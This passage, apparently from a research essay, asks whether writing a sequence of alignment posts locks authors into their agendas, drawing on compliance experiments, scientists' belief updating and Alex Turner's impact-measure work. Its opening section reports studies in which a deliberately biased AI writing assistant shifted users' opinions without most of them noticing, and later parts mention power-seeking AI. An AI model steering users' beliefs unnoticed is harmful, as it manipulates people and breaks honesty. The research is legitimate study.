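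The later information in this experiment was good, unlike the group's answers in Deutsch and Gerard's, so holding on to the first estimate was a mistake. Because the task has a right answer, the experimenters can measure how far off people were, which nobody can do for an alignment agenda. But participants don't argue for their estimates. A participant who states a number has no reasons to defend and nothing invested in the number beyond a wish not to look inconsistent. An author has more invested, but she also has reasons that she can check one by one against the new information. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

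### When a writing assistant takes a side

In the induced-compliance experiments, the researcher chooses the side and the participant finds the arguments. Since 2023, several experiments have instead let people write what they like while an AI model suggests how to continue. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model set up to argue one side, and the others wrote without it. Five hundred independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. Writing with the model shifted the opinions in the posts toward its side, and it also shifted the writers' own attitudes in a survey afterwards.

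Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this with two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about political and social issues with a biased autocomplete. Their attitudes moved towards the model's position, and most did not notice that it was biased or that it had influenced them. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

In these experiments, some participants read similar suggestions as plain text without writing alongside them, and their views moved less than those of participants who wrote with the suggestions. This agrees with Janis and King's finding, made seventy years earlier with far fewer people, that speakers change more than listeners. Self-persuasion alone explains the result less well, because people who accept a suggested sentence haven't had to think of the reason in it. Perhaps they adopt the sentence as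 their own and later count it among their reasons. Or they may read the finished post and infer what they think from it, as self-perception theory suggests.

The surveys came right after the writing, so nobody knows whether the change lasts until the next post. If it does, stepwise lock-in will be harder to detect. A researcher who drafts a whole sequence with the same assistant could grow steadily more confident in the views the assistant tends to favour. To an outside observer, she would look just like an author locked in by her own earlier posts, although she would have drifted the same way without publishing any of them.

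## How a series of posts compares with the experiments

An author who publishes a sequence writes out her reasons, like the students who argued for higher fees. She also moves from modest claims to bolder ones, somewhat as the housewives went from answering questions about soap to allowing a search of their cupboards. None of the experiments so far combines the two. Parts of the foot-in-the-door procedure can still be matched to parts of a sequence, some much better than others.

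| In the experiment | In a sequence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Small first request | Opening post, often a statement of the problem | Loose |
| Requester | Readers, an editor, or nobody | Usually poor |
| Delay between requests | Days or weeks between posts | Good |
| Target request | The next post, or a decision to go on with the agenda | Poor |
| Control group | A colleague with the same evidence who has published nothing | Usually missing |

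The delay between posts does not rule out a foot-in-the-door effect. Christiano promised a new post every two or three days, and Chartrand and colleagues found that a larger second request from the same person worked after two days but not immediately.

The comparison fits less well for the first request. Isenberg and Brauer describe foot-in-the-door and its relatives as undemanding acts that prepare people for a demanding request, but an opening post may take as long to write as the tenth. Instead, the claims become harder to accept as a sequence goes on. Post one might argue that current training methods could fail, which most readers of the Alignment Forum already accept, and post eight that one particular scheme would prevent the failure. In the foot-in-the-door experiments, the second request was more demanding to carry out, but it did not ask anyone to assert something harder to believe.

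The target request is the hardest part of the experiments to match to a series of posts. It could be writing the next post, in which case a finished sequence shows only compliance. It could be accepting the conclusion, in which case someone has to ask the author what she believes, preferably in private. Or it could be taking a job or a grant to pursue the agenda, but that choice depends on much besides her posts. A critic who cites a completed sequence as proof of lock-in has evidence only about the first of these.

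A post meets Cialdini's conditions because it is active, public and effortful, and the author usually chose to write it, unless her employer set the topic. But the experiments behind those conditions studied people who were responding to somebody else, and in several ways a serial author is not doing that.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The housewives had a caller waiting on the line, whereas most authors can stop without the awkwardness of refusing anyone. The web experiment by Guéguen and Jacob suggests that a request does not need a human voice, but their pages did make a request. Some authors are in a situation closer to the experiments. When the LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 with a promise of about one post a day, the people writing those posts had an organiser and an audience expecting them. Readers who ask when the next part is coming create a similar expectation.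 Foot-in-the-door research gives some reason to expect that these authors will deliver the post, but much less reason to expect that they will believe what it argues.

The author also chooses what to post next, whereas Freedman and Fraser made the same large request to everyone. Apart from luck and the flaws in their design, a difference between their groups had to come from the first request. An author who follows a modest post with a bold one may have planned both from the start, in which case the modest post did not cause the bold one. She can also respond to a good objection by narrowing the next post or devoting it to the objection, while the housewives could only accept or refuse the two-hour search.

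The topics also differ. Dillard and colleagues found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, and a petition for beautiful scenery draws no rebuttal. A post about alignment may draw the best objection its author has ever heard before she writes the next post. Publishing therefore gives her reasons to change her mind as well as a reason to stay consistent. The foot-in-the-door experiments could detect only the effect of wanting to stay consistent, because participants learned nothing between the two requests about whether the second was a good idea.

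Some authors are paid to write, and payment changes what people conclude from their own behaviour. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, gave some people a dollar for signing a petition about homelessness. These people were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and less likely to agree two days later to work on a canned food drive. Self-perception theory predicts both results.

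If this carries over, a salaried researcher should infer less about her own convictions from her posts than a student who writes unpaid in the evenings. Her salary explains why she writes, but it may not explain why she defends this approach rather than another. Funding for this agenda in particular would explain that, but if her employer left the choice to her, she still has to account for it. So unpaid newcomers are probably the most exposed to self-perception, and established researchers with a dedicated grant are less exposed, though the grant may keep them on the agenda for other reasons.

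The most important difference is that posts contain reasons. A homeowner learns nothing about road safety by putting a sign in her window, but an author who spends three weeks on an argument may find that it is better than she thought, and if it is, she should become more confident. Foot-in-the-door researchers did not have to separate justified from unjustified agreement, because there is no correct answer to whether a woman should let five men look through her cupboards. The difficulty for a serial author is telling whether her added confidence is justified.

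### "Cached Selves"

LessWrong's readers have known about this research since 2009, the site's first year, when Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk warned in *Cached Selves* that almost anything people say without obvious outside pressure can change how they see themselves for a long time. On their account, the brain stores what people have said and done as a record of who they are, and they go on believing things they first said for poor reasons. For example, a manager who tells his staff to follow the rules because he wants them to follow his own may come to believe in rules generally.

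They applied the warning to people who argue for a cause, including a "rationalist" one. Someone who speaks to win over newcomers, donors or collaborators is liable to drift towards what her allies want to hear. This danger differs from lock-in, where an author keeps her position, but the two would look alike once her allies are mostly people who liked her earlier posts.

Their evidence is Festinger and Carlsmith's dollar experiment, Freedman's toy robot experiment, and the lawn-sign study. They give the control figure for the lawn signs as 19%, but the correct figure is 16.7%, or 4 people out of 24. The error is small and works against their own argument, since the real gap between the groups is slightly wider. They also repeat the unsupported claim that nearly everyone accepted the small sign.

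Their reading of the result as "medium-term attitude change" matters more than either slip, because Freedman and Fraser recorded only whether people agreed to the large sign. One commenter suggested that the homeowners had changed their attitude to requests from strangers at the door, which is close to Freedman and Fraser's own guess. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, thought that small signs on the neighbours' property might have made signs seem acceptable. That might help to explain the 76%, but not the rise among people who were first asked to sign a petition, since nobody handed out small signs on their blocks.

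In a 2021 note at the top of the post, its writer says they believe that a large majority of priming studies failed to replicate, though they haven't looked into it in depth. They still use many of the post's remedies and find them helpful, but say that anyone who comes to agree should not do so because of the cited studies. Priming research, which examines how passing cues affect behaviour, is a separate literature that the post only compares with its own subject, so the reason given in the note doesn't quite apply to the experiments in the post.

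The advice is still sound. The lawn-sign study was small, and free choice made no difference in the 39-laboratory replication. A Macmillan Learning blogger suggests that teachers use Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski's attempt to repeat the household survey, in Poland in 2003 and Ukraine in 2013, to discuss why studies may not replicate when researchers copy them exactly.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

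Salamon and Rayhawk list about fifteen remedies for consideration, without recommending them. A commenter who asked readers for data on the remedies called them "just a list of guesses". That is a little too harsh, because a few follow from experiments.

One precaution is to avoid petitions and other statements made at someone else's prompting. Cialdini says he is rarely willing to sign a petition any more, even for a position he supports. The average effect in foot-in-the-door experiments supports his caution as far as compliance goes. An alignment author could similarly be careful about promising an editor eight posts before writing two.

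Another remedy is to write critiques of one's own views. The fee-rise essays moved students slightly towards a position they opposed, so writing a critique ought to move an author slightly away from her own position. But she may write a weak objection, answer it easily, and end up more confident than before. According to the post, Yudkowsky had reasons to be cautious about this remedy.

The newer evidence is unfavourable to two remedies. "Treat $1 like a gun" tells readers to treat anything they said under slight pressure as forced, so that they don't take it as evidence of their beliefs. Salamon and Rayhawk also suggest becoming comfortable with lying, so that a person can say what her group demands while privately thinking something else. In the comments, Salamon defended this on the grounds that people under strong and visible pressure are less likely to believe what they say. But the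 students whom experimenters simply told to argue for higher fees changed their views as much as those who felt free to refuse. Knowing that she didn't choose the words would therefore probably protect an author less than Salamon and Rayhawk hoped. Another commenter worried that skill at lying to others might become skill at lying to oneself, and the experiments don't rule that out.

The evidence on anonymity conflicts. Publicity mattered in Gonzales and Hancock's experiment, but signing the sheet made no difference to Deutsch and Gerard's students. The commenters' experiences differ too. One used throwaway accounts to argue for views he doubted, partly to break his habit of staying consistent and partly to attract good criticism, which he found especially useful. Another thought he worried less about defending a position when he was truly anonymous, but was also more easily persuaded by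 a group's consensus. A third used the same name everywhere so that concern for his reputation would keep him to his standards. Anonymity is also of limited use to a professional researcher, who needs people to know which work is hers.

The post's suggestion that an author tell readers in advance that she often changes her mind is a guess with some indirect support. The post similarly suggests that a person who has just come to agree with a platform describe herself as someone who changes her opinions through conversation, not as a supporter. Both suggestions rely on people's desire to be consistent, but with a habit of changing their minds instead of with a position. Burger and Caldwell found that telling people they were helpful had the opposite effect to paying them, so a label can influence what people do next. But they tested a label for kindness with a request for kindness two days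 later. An author who calls herself open-minded may simply feel open-minded and examine the next objection less carefully.

Leaving a line of retreat means avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to retract. No experiment in this literature tests it. It should help an author who mainly fears looking inconsistent, but hardly help one who wants to be consistent for her own sake. Vague claims are also difficult for critics to refute, and an author who is never refuted has less reason to retreat. Making a definite claim and stating the condition for abandoning it seems to make both retreat and refutation easier, though this too is untested.

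Other suggestions are supported by a loose analogy at most. These include travelling to break with past behaviour, imagining that one has just inherited one's life from somebody else, and deliberately distrusting impressions that come from one's friends. As an example of the last, the post describes a writer who discounts her views about the singularity because she spends time with people who expect it. She has no way of knowing how large the discount should be, and she will overcorrect if the true distortion is small.

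Falk and Zimmermann's experiment supports holding off on stating an estimate until the information is in. A commenter proposed something similar called "thought quarantine", a waiting period before adopting new ideas. Neither is a test of the related habit of reworking conclusions from the raw data instead of relying on memory of what the data implied. But an author with a long chain of posts would have a good reason to go back to the data even if the pull of consistency didn't exist.

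### Five posts that depend on each other

Suppose that a sequence has five posts, each making one claim, and that the conclusion needs all five. The author thinks the first claim is 90% likely, and each later claim 90% likely if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is the product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

Five steps that are each 90% likely support a conclusion that is only 59% likely. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 98% likely.

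Now a commenter finds a serious problem in post two, and the author lowers that claim to 50% without changing the others:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33

The conclusion falls from more likely than not to one chance in three.

An author who treats accepted posts as settled will be 90% confident when she finishes post five, because she asks only how likely its claim is if the earlier posts are true. The objection to post two doesn't change her answer, since she is still assuming that post two is true. She is 31 points too confident before the objection and 57 points too confident after it.

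People can make this error without any wish to be consistent. She could make it in a private notebook, and so could a reader who followed the whole series without writing anything. A series makes the error easier, because a later post can link to part two without repeating its argument or its remaining doubts.

The example assumes that the conclusion fails if any step does, which is often too strict. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the conclusion holds for some other reason when the chain breaks. The author's confidence is then 71% before the objection and 53% after it, a drop of 18 points instead of 26. A researcher who knows of other routes to the conclusion can reasonably be calmer about an objection than her critics expect. But she should be able to say what those routes are, and she is more convincing if she mentioned them before the objection appeared.

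The arithmetic also helps to tell a simple mistake from lock-in. An author who forgot to multiply should lower her estimate when shown the calculation. A locked-in author would look for a way to keep the old figure, perhaps by raising her confidence in the other four posts. That can't work if she leaves post two at 50%, because the whole argument can't then exceed 50%, even if she is certain of the other four. To get back to 59%, she has to reject the objection or find another route to the conclusion.

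### Other reasons to persist

Suppose an author is still defending her agenda after ten posts and two serious objections. Stepwise lock-in would explain this, but so would at least five other things, and each would produce different evidence.

She may have learned that the agenda is good. If so, her confidence should rise and fall with the results, and she should drop the parts that fail. She should be able to say what she found out and when. Colleagues who study the same results should change their views in the same direction, even if they have published nothing, and her predictions along the way should come true about as often as she expected.

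Specialization can keep a researcher on an agenda even if her confidence in it falls. After several years she knows the methods, the literature and the people. If a rival agenda is twice as promising but she would work on it at a third of her usual speed for the first year, she does more good that year by staying. She would probably admit doubts fairly freely, since her reason for staying doesn't depend on the agenda being right. If she did move, it would probably be to a problem that uses the same skills. If specialization is what keeps researchers on an agenda, those with the same training should stay equally long whether or not they wrote a series of posts.

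Sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered, and people often treat it as a reason to continue. Salamon and Rayhawk adapt the term when they advise readers to ignore "sunk words". An author can put a lot of work into notes that nobody sees, and she can publish a bold claim that took her ten minutes. If effort keeps her committed to a position, two years of unpublished work should commit her as firmly as two years of posts. The ten-minute claim should also be hard to give up if she is committed by what she has said publicly.

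Money and reputation depend on what other people will reward. A researcher with a two-year grant for her agenda has good reason to keep working on it until the grant ends. One would expect researchers to change direction more often when grants end or they change jobs, and to have more doubts in private than they express in public. Financial and job security should weaken these incentives, which is presumably why "Cached Selves" lists tenure and independent wealth among its remedies.

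Reputation is harder to separate from lock-in, because the posts created the reputation. An author who continued for her readers' approval should lose interest when they do. Cialdini's account implies that a real commitment would outlast their approval, because by then she would have found new reasons for it.

Selection can make people who finish a series look stubborn even if writing it didn't make them so. If 100 people each publish the first post of a sequence, and after every post one in five of those remaining meets an objection she can't answer and gives up, about 13 will publish a tenth post. An observer who looks only at finished sequences will see 13 authors whom no objection ever moved, and may conclude that writing ten posts makes people stubborn, although the other 87 changed their minds. If selection is at work, the authors who finish should already have been more confident than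 those who quit, or better at answering critics, in their first posts, and their confidence should stay roughly level from post to post. To see this, an observer has to follow everyone who published a first post, including those who stopped at two.

Stepwise lock-in should look different from all of these. An author should respond less to a good objection than someone who knows as much, has worked as hard and has the same funding, but has not published. The gap should widen as she publishes more, even if the new posts contain no new evidence. As Gilbert's argument about the shock series suggests, she should resist an objection to a late post more strongly if it also undermines earlier ones. She should still be overconfident in private, after the grant has ended. If she is firm only in public, reputation is the likelier explanation.

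Some of these traces would be visible in the posts, but an experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give volunteers an unfamiliar five-step argument with the evidence for each step, then randomly assign them to publish it in instalments under their own names, write the same instalments privately, or only read it. Everyone would then see the same flaw in step two and estimate the probability of the conclusion, once before seeing the steps' probabilities multiplied together and once after. Readers and private writers whose first estimates were too high should correct them. If the estimates of those who had published stayed higher even after they saw the calculation, that would be lock-in of belief. Asking participants which argument they wanted to work on next would separately test the effect on their choice of work.

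If publishing had as large an effect as Vaidis and colleagues found for writing an essay (d = 0.26), the study would need about 230 people per group, nearly 700 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups. The Alignment Forum has only 107 posts under its *Research Agendas* heading, so most of the volunteers would have to be students or members of the public, arguing for something they had first heard of that week.

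## How scientists revise or keep their positions

Nobody has run that experiment, on alignment researchers or anyone else. But several teams have studied working scientists, who, unlike most participants in compliance experiments, have careers and reputations to protect. None of these teams randomly assigned scientists to publish in instalments, so their results can't isolate the effect of serial publication. The results do show how much persistence to expect from researchers who haven't published a series of posts. If ordinary scientists already hold on to their topics and beliefs for other reasons, we don't need serial publication to explain why a serial author does the same.

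### What it costs to change topic

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, examined millions of papers and patents and measured how far each one was from its author's previous work. For a paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the author had cited in recent years. The impact of new work fell steeply as people moved further from their previous work. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty and found that it had grown over five decades.

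Researchers whose work is going badly may be the most likely to change topic, in which case the change itself wouldn't be what lowers their impact. The team therefore also looked at external events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and found the penalty there too. Staying with a topic is therefore often a sensible choice, and this is the best evidence that specialization can explain a good deal of persistence without a psychological explanation.

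In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but wrote that the team had said little about the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator suggested that the penalty might partly reflect when rewards arrive or how journals' preferences change, and questioned defining research areas by journal instead of by field.

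Two alignment researchers with rival agendas may cite the same papers and post on the same forum, so a move from one agenda to the other would count as a small pivot or none at all. The pivot penalty is a good reason for an alignment researcher not to move to a distant field such as marine biology, but a much weaker reason for her to prefer the agenda she wrote ten posts about to the one her office mate works on.

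Newcomers are also at a disadvantage when they change disciplines. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply to PhD programmes outside their earlier discipline do worse in admissions, even though they have not yet built up the expertise, contacts or reputation that an established scientist would lose by moving. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, but the evidence is only suggestive.

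Admissions committees' doubts about applicants from other fields were probably justified in part. If the committees were turning away good applicants out of prejudice against outsiders, those who did get in should be unusually strong, but they are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. Poor support from their departments may also explain some of their struggles.

Both studies look at what researchers work on and how well that work does, measured mainly by citations, but a well-cited agenda can still be wrong. The penalty makes it prudent for a researcher to stay with her agenda, but it isn't evidence that the agenda will succeed.

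### How far beliefs move after a replication

Beliefs are harder to track, because researchers must ask the same people before and after the evidence arrives. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, did this with 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards. Each read summaries of up to three published findings and estimated the true size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (d above 0.1). Large teams were already repeating those studies but had not yet made the results public. The psychologists read the replication results 12 to 18 months later and gave new estimates.

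McDiarmid compared their answers with a Bayesian calculation that combines each person's first estimate with the replication result, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. Suppose a psychologist thinks the effect is about 0.25 and is 85% sure it is more than trivial. A large replication then finds 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Under this calculation, her confidence should drop to 27%.

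| Replication should have made them | Before | After | Calculated | Their own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less confident | 63% | 28% | 5% | 31% |
| more confident | 68% | 80% | 97% | 70% |

(The figures are average probabilities that the effect was more than trivial. Only some of the psychologists made forecasts.)

They moved in the right direction, and a fall from 63% to 28% is a big change of mind. But they went only about three fifths of the way when the news was bad and two fifths when it was good.

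The calculation takes each replication at face value, which is a little unfair to the psychologists, who may reasonably suspect that a replication failed because of problems with translation or because students have changed since the original study. But to justify lowering their confidence in the original effect only to 28%, they would need to think there was about a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative about that effect, which is a lot of doubt about studies of this size and quality. Even psychologists who gave a replication top marks for quality and closeness to the original lowered their confidence only to 17% after it failed, when they should have reached 4%.

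McDiarmid expected motivated reasoning to explain the shortfall but found little sign of it. Psychologists with strong prior beliefs didn't clearly become harsher about a replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result. Among psychologists who started with the same belief, those more invested in a finding did end up slightly more confident in it, but only by about two percentage points for each step on a five-point scale of investment, which is small compared with the 23-point shortfall. Expertise in confirmation bias made no difference, while people who scored higher on intellectual humility revised their beliefs somewhat more.

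The most likely remaining explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever they learned first, whether or not they care about it. A serial author who revises her position less than a good objection warrants is behaving like psychologists who had nothing to defend. Blaming lock-in from her earlier posts requires showing that she revises less than they did.

The forecasts in the last column also bear on one of the untested remedies, stating in advance what would change one's mind. During the first round, about half of the psychologists saw six possible replication results and wrote down how they would respond to each. When the real results came, they moved at least as far as they had said they would, though both their forecasts and their actual revisions were smaller than Bayesian updating called for.

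Of the 1,820 psychologists who completed the first round, 482 did not accept the invitation to the second, and people who dislike changing their minds may have been overrepresented among them. McDiarmid also had to infer each person's full belief distribution from two answers.

In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons studied 214 scientists who had a stake in the evidence because they were collecting data for one or more of six replication projects. The scientists rated their belief in the original effect before they started, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and again after seeing everyone's. They changed their minds too much. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, almost regardless of the size of the effect they had found.

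One study found that researchers revise their beliefs too little, and the other found that they revise them too much. Both could be right if researchers respond mainly to whether a result is significant and too little to how much data is behind it. A null result from one laboratory is weak evidence and should lower belief slightly, while a null result from dozens of laboratories should almost settle the matter. A researcher who lowers their belief by the same moderate amount in both cases will overreact to the first and underreact to the second. Consistent with this, Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, found that when psychology researchers read about four experiments testing one theory, their belief in it rose with the number of significant results.

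Scientists may also become more confident in a hypothesis by analysing the data themselves. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes a project in which teams of researchers analysed whether religious people report higher well-being. Before seeing the data, 74% of the teams thought this likely, and 95% did afterwards. Just under half of the teams raised their rating of the hypothesis, 10% lowered it, and the rest didn't change it. The evidence may well have justified this shift. The project had no comparison group that read the results without producing them, so it can't show whether doing the analysis added to the teams' confidence.

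In all these studies, the scientists were mostly judging other people's claims. The studies show that researchers as a group can change their minds, but not how a researcher treats a claim published under her own name.

### Losing confidence in one's own findings

In 2017, three psychologists set up the Loss-of-Confidence Project after Dana Carney stated publicly that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped report. They invited other psychologists to make similar statements about their own work, and separately ran an anonymous survey of scientists in various fields. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney, et al., 2021) reports the results of both.

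Of the 316 scientists who answered the survey, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. The most common reason was that they had used questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. But the loss of confidence was on public record in only 17% of the cases (roughly 24 of 139 people), usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post with no direct link to the original article.

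The sample isn't representative, since the survey circulated on mailing lists and social media pages where people were already discussing such problems. The share who have lost confidence could be quite different among scientists in general. Still, anyone who judged these respondents by their published record would have wrongly concluded that most of the 115 still believed what they had written. Similarly, the fact that an alignment author hasn't corrected her old posts is only weak evidence that she still believes them, and an observer who measures lock-in by counting retractions will greatly overestimate it.

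The reasons for keeping quiet are informative too. Respondents could give several:

- 68% weren't sure enough of their loss of confidence.
- 46% thought it unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention.
- 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings.
- 25% knew of no suitable place to publish it, and 25% didn't know how best to put it.
- 24% worried about how others would see it.

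Scientists who kept quiet about doubts in their own findings most often say they weren't sure the doubts were right, and least often say they feared for their reputations. People may prefer to remember having been unsure than having been afraid, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. But uncertainty is a real obstacle, because a journal gives a scientist who is 60% sure she was wrong few ways to say so short of a correction or a retraction. A forum author can lower a stated probability without withdrawing anything, or add a note at the top of the old post. "Cached Selves" received such a note from its author in 2021.

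The public call brought in 13 statements, although about 12% of the survey respondents, or 38 people, said they had a case that would have qualified. In one statement, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann described their finding that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more often managers. Another researcher reanalysed an expanded version of their data and overturned the result. Silberzahn and Uhlmann helped write the correction, and the experience led them to a new line of research in which many analysts test one hypothesis on the same data. In another statement, Thomas Zentall, who studies how pigeons choose between rewards, reported that longer training contradicted one of his conclusions. He added a mechanism to his explanation and continued studying pigeons.

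Both gave up a claim, but only one changed direction as a result, and neither seems unreasonable. An author who retracts the fourth post in a series and goes on to write the eleventh may be doing what Zentall did. Christopher Chabris's statement concerns a 1992 article on chess masters. By his account, he lost some faith in its method several years later, when he permanently set aside the data from a related experiment, so his doubts seem to have long preceded his public statement.

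### Whether admitting error harms a reputation

The scientists who kept quiet for fear of their reputation may have been right to do so. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had blogged that the effect was probably not real. For half of them, the finding was one of their own that they were proud of, and for the other half it was a prominent finding by someone else. Depending on the version, the original scientist then posted either that the effect looked wrong or that it still seemed real. Participants rated the damage on 15 items, from 1 (least) to 5 (worst).

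Participants who imagined that the finding was their own expected average damage of 2.87, while those judging another scientist put it at 2.24. This second group rated the damage lower when the scientist admitted the error (2.09) than when the scientist didn't (2.38), mainly because of how they viewed the original finding and the person's quality as a scientist. Participants who imagined themselves in the story expected admitting the error to make almost no difference.

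Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the harm. That is likely, but half the participants guessed what other scientists would think, while the other half said what they themselves would think. People tend to describe themselves as fairer than their colleagues, so the real harm may lie between the two figures. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a later article, treats the same data mainly as evidence that researchers are worried, and argues that the worry may be well founded.

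It cites a much larger survey, *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016), in which 4,786 American adults rated a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, then rated X again after various events. The table gives the changes in units of d for the events with published figures.

| What happened after publication | Ability | Ethics |
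|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

When another researcher failed to replicate a scientist's result, the scientist's standing fell, and it fell furthest if the scientist criticised the replication. But it rose above its starting point if the scientist agreed that the original result might be wrong or ran a follow-up study to find out why the results differed. So scientists who concede or investigate have little reason to fear losing standing, unlike those who keep defending the original result.

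Moving on without checking did the most harm to a scientist's reputation, which is a problem for an author who wants to leave an agenda quietly. A separate sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar ratings overall but were more forgiving about moving on. These researchers thought a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results, even though they rated the second a better scientist. So an author who believes her career depends on a bold agenda may keep defending it, even if she correctly expects her colleagues to respect her for admitting she was wrong.

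All of these people were rating imaginary scientists about whom they knew almost nothing. In real disputes people take sides, and the effect of conceding may depend on who is watching. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s by Cialdini and others in which the winner of a brief argument thought more of the person who gave way, but onlookers thought less of them. If the same holds in a comment thread, an author who concedes would gain respect from her critic and lose a little from everyone else reading. But the people in those arguments gave in quickly, and an author who concedes after three careful exchanges may look better.

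### Forecasters who publish again and again

People in forecasting tournaments publish their judgements in series and often change them. They put probabilities on future events, such as whether a government will fall by June, and can revise them until the question closes. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less accurate ones tended to confirm their first judgement or make rare, large changes.

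How often someone revises an estimate matters as much as the size of each revision. A single three-point revision barely changes the estimate, but ten in the same direction can take it from 70% to 40%. Political news mostly arrives in small pieces, so small revisions suit it. They would be a mistake after a replication with thousands of participants, which warrants a large revision.

The study shows that people can keep restating a position on the record without getting stuck to it. In Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, by contrast, people who stated an estimate first made less use of later information. Tournament forecasters also state an estimate first, but they know that the question will have an answer, that their score depends on being right at the end, and that everyone else is revising too. The study doesn't show that frequent revising makes anyone more accurate, since better forecasters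 may follow the news more closely and have more to revise.

A sequence offers few of these conditions. Posts normally extend earlier ones rather than replacing them as a forecaster's updates do, and there is no date on which an agenda turns out to be true or false. An author could still borrow the forecaster's habit by stating in each post her current probability for the conclusion and for each earlier step. Readers could then check whether she raises the figure after nearly every post. If she does, and could have predicted that she would, she should have started higher or is counting the same evidence twice, because a forecaster who uses her information well can't predict which way her next revision will go.

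## What authors of alignment sequences did afterwards

Some authors post about their alignment agendas for years, so readers can compare their first claims with their latest ones. This section covers Alex Turner, John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes and Paul Christiano. Each published a linked series of at least four posts setting out an agenda, and each has a public record of at least two years since the first post. Other people would also qualify. The selection deliberately includes both people who kept their agenda and people who left it, so it can't show how often authors give up.

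### Turner and impact measures

Alex Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when he began working on impact measures, which are mathematical penalties meant to stop an AI system from doing anything drastic while it pursues its goal. Writing as TurnTrout (2019), he asked in *Reframing Impact* why some events seem like big deals to us and whether most agents achieve their goals best by seeking power. In the opening post, also called *Reframing Impact*, he claimed that an impact measure might offer something no earlier proposal had, a way to keep a powerful AI system from doing great harm whatever flawed goal it has.

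The 15 posts depend closely on each other. In the first part, Turner argues that an event has an impact on someone when it changes their ability to get what they want. He then argues that most goals give a capable agent reason to gain power over its surroundings, and that this is why badly chosen goals tend to end in catastrophe. Finally, he proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. This proposal depends on the earlier argument about power, because a penalty on gaining power won't prevent catastrophes that don't come from power-seeking.

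Turner spent about 700 hours on the series over nine months. In the last post he put probabilities on his main claims, so he was not treating the earlier steps as settled. He was 70% confident that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because of power-seeking, and 85% confident that, if so, an idealised version of AUP would prevent catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives about 60% for the argument as a whole. He thought there was only a 25% chance that a simple equation exists that would achieve this.

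Some people doubted impact measures from early on. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner because of the way Turner went about research, but wrote that the work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems, and that various other researchers agreed. He consulted people he trusted who were excited about impact measures, and thought the grant needed their support.

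Turner continued until June 2022. He wrote a follow-up series of eleven posts that extends the mathematics of power-seeking. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, they discussed one paper on AUP and another on power-seeking.

In early 2022, as his doctorate was ending, he began working with Quintin Pope on shard theory, the idea that trained agents have many goals, each active in particular situations, instead of one fixed goal. That year he also published a list of his mistakes. He wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and that AUP was pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better.

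He gave several reasons for staying so long. Proving theorems about well-defined problems felt good. In 2019 Filan had suggested that he draw up an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. He had put it off, telling himself to read more papers first, which he now called a rationalisation. He had worried about upvotes and about someone tearing apart one of his posts in the comments. He also suspected that he had clung to hope for the older approaches until he had a different reason to be hopeful.

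Turner comes closest of the four to describing lock-in, but he describes something slightly different. He says that his audience made him want to be safe from criticism and that he was comfortable working on the mathematics, not that having written *Reframing Impact* made him defend it. A student who had proved the same theorems without publishing them might have stayed for the mathematics alone. Turner was also looking back from a new theory that made the old work seem misguided, so he may have judged it harshly.

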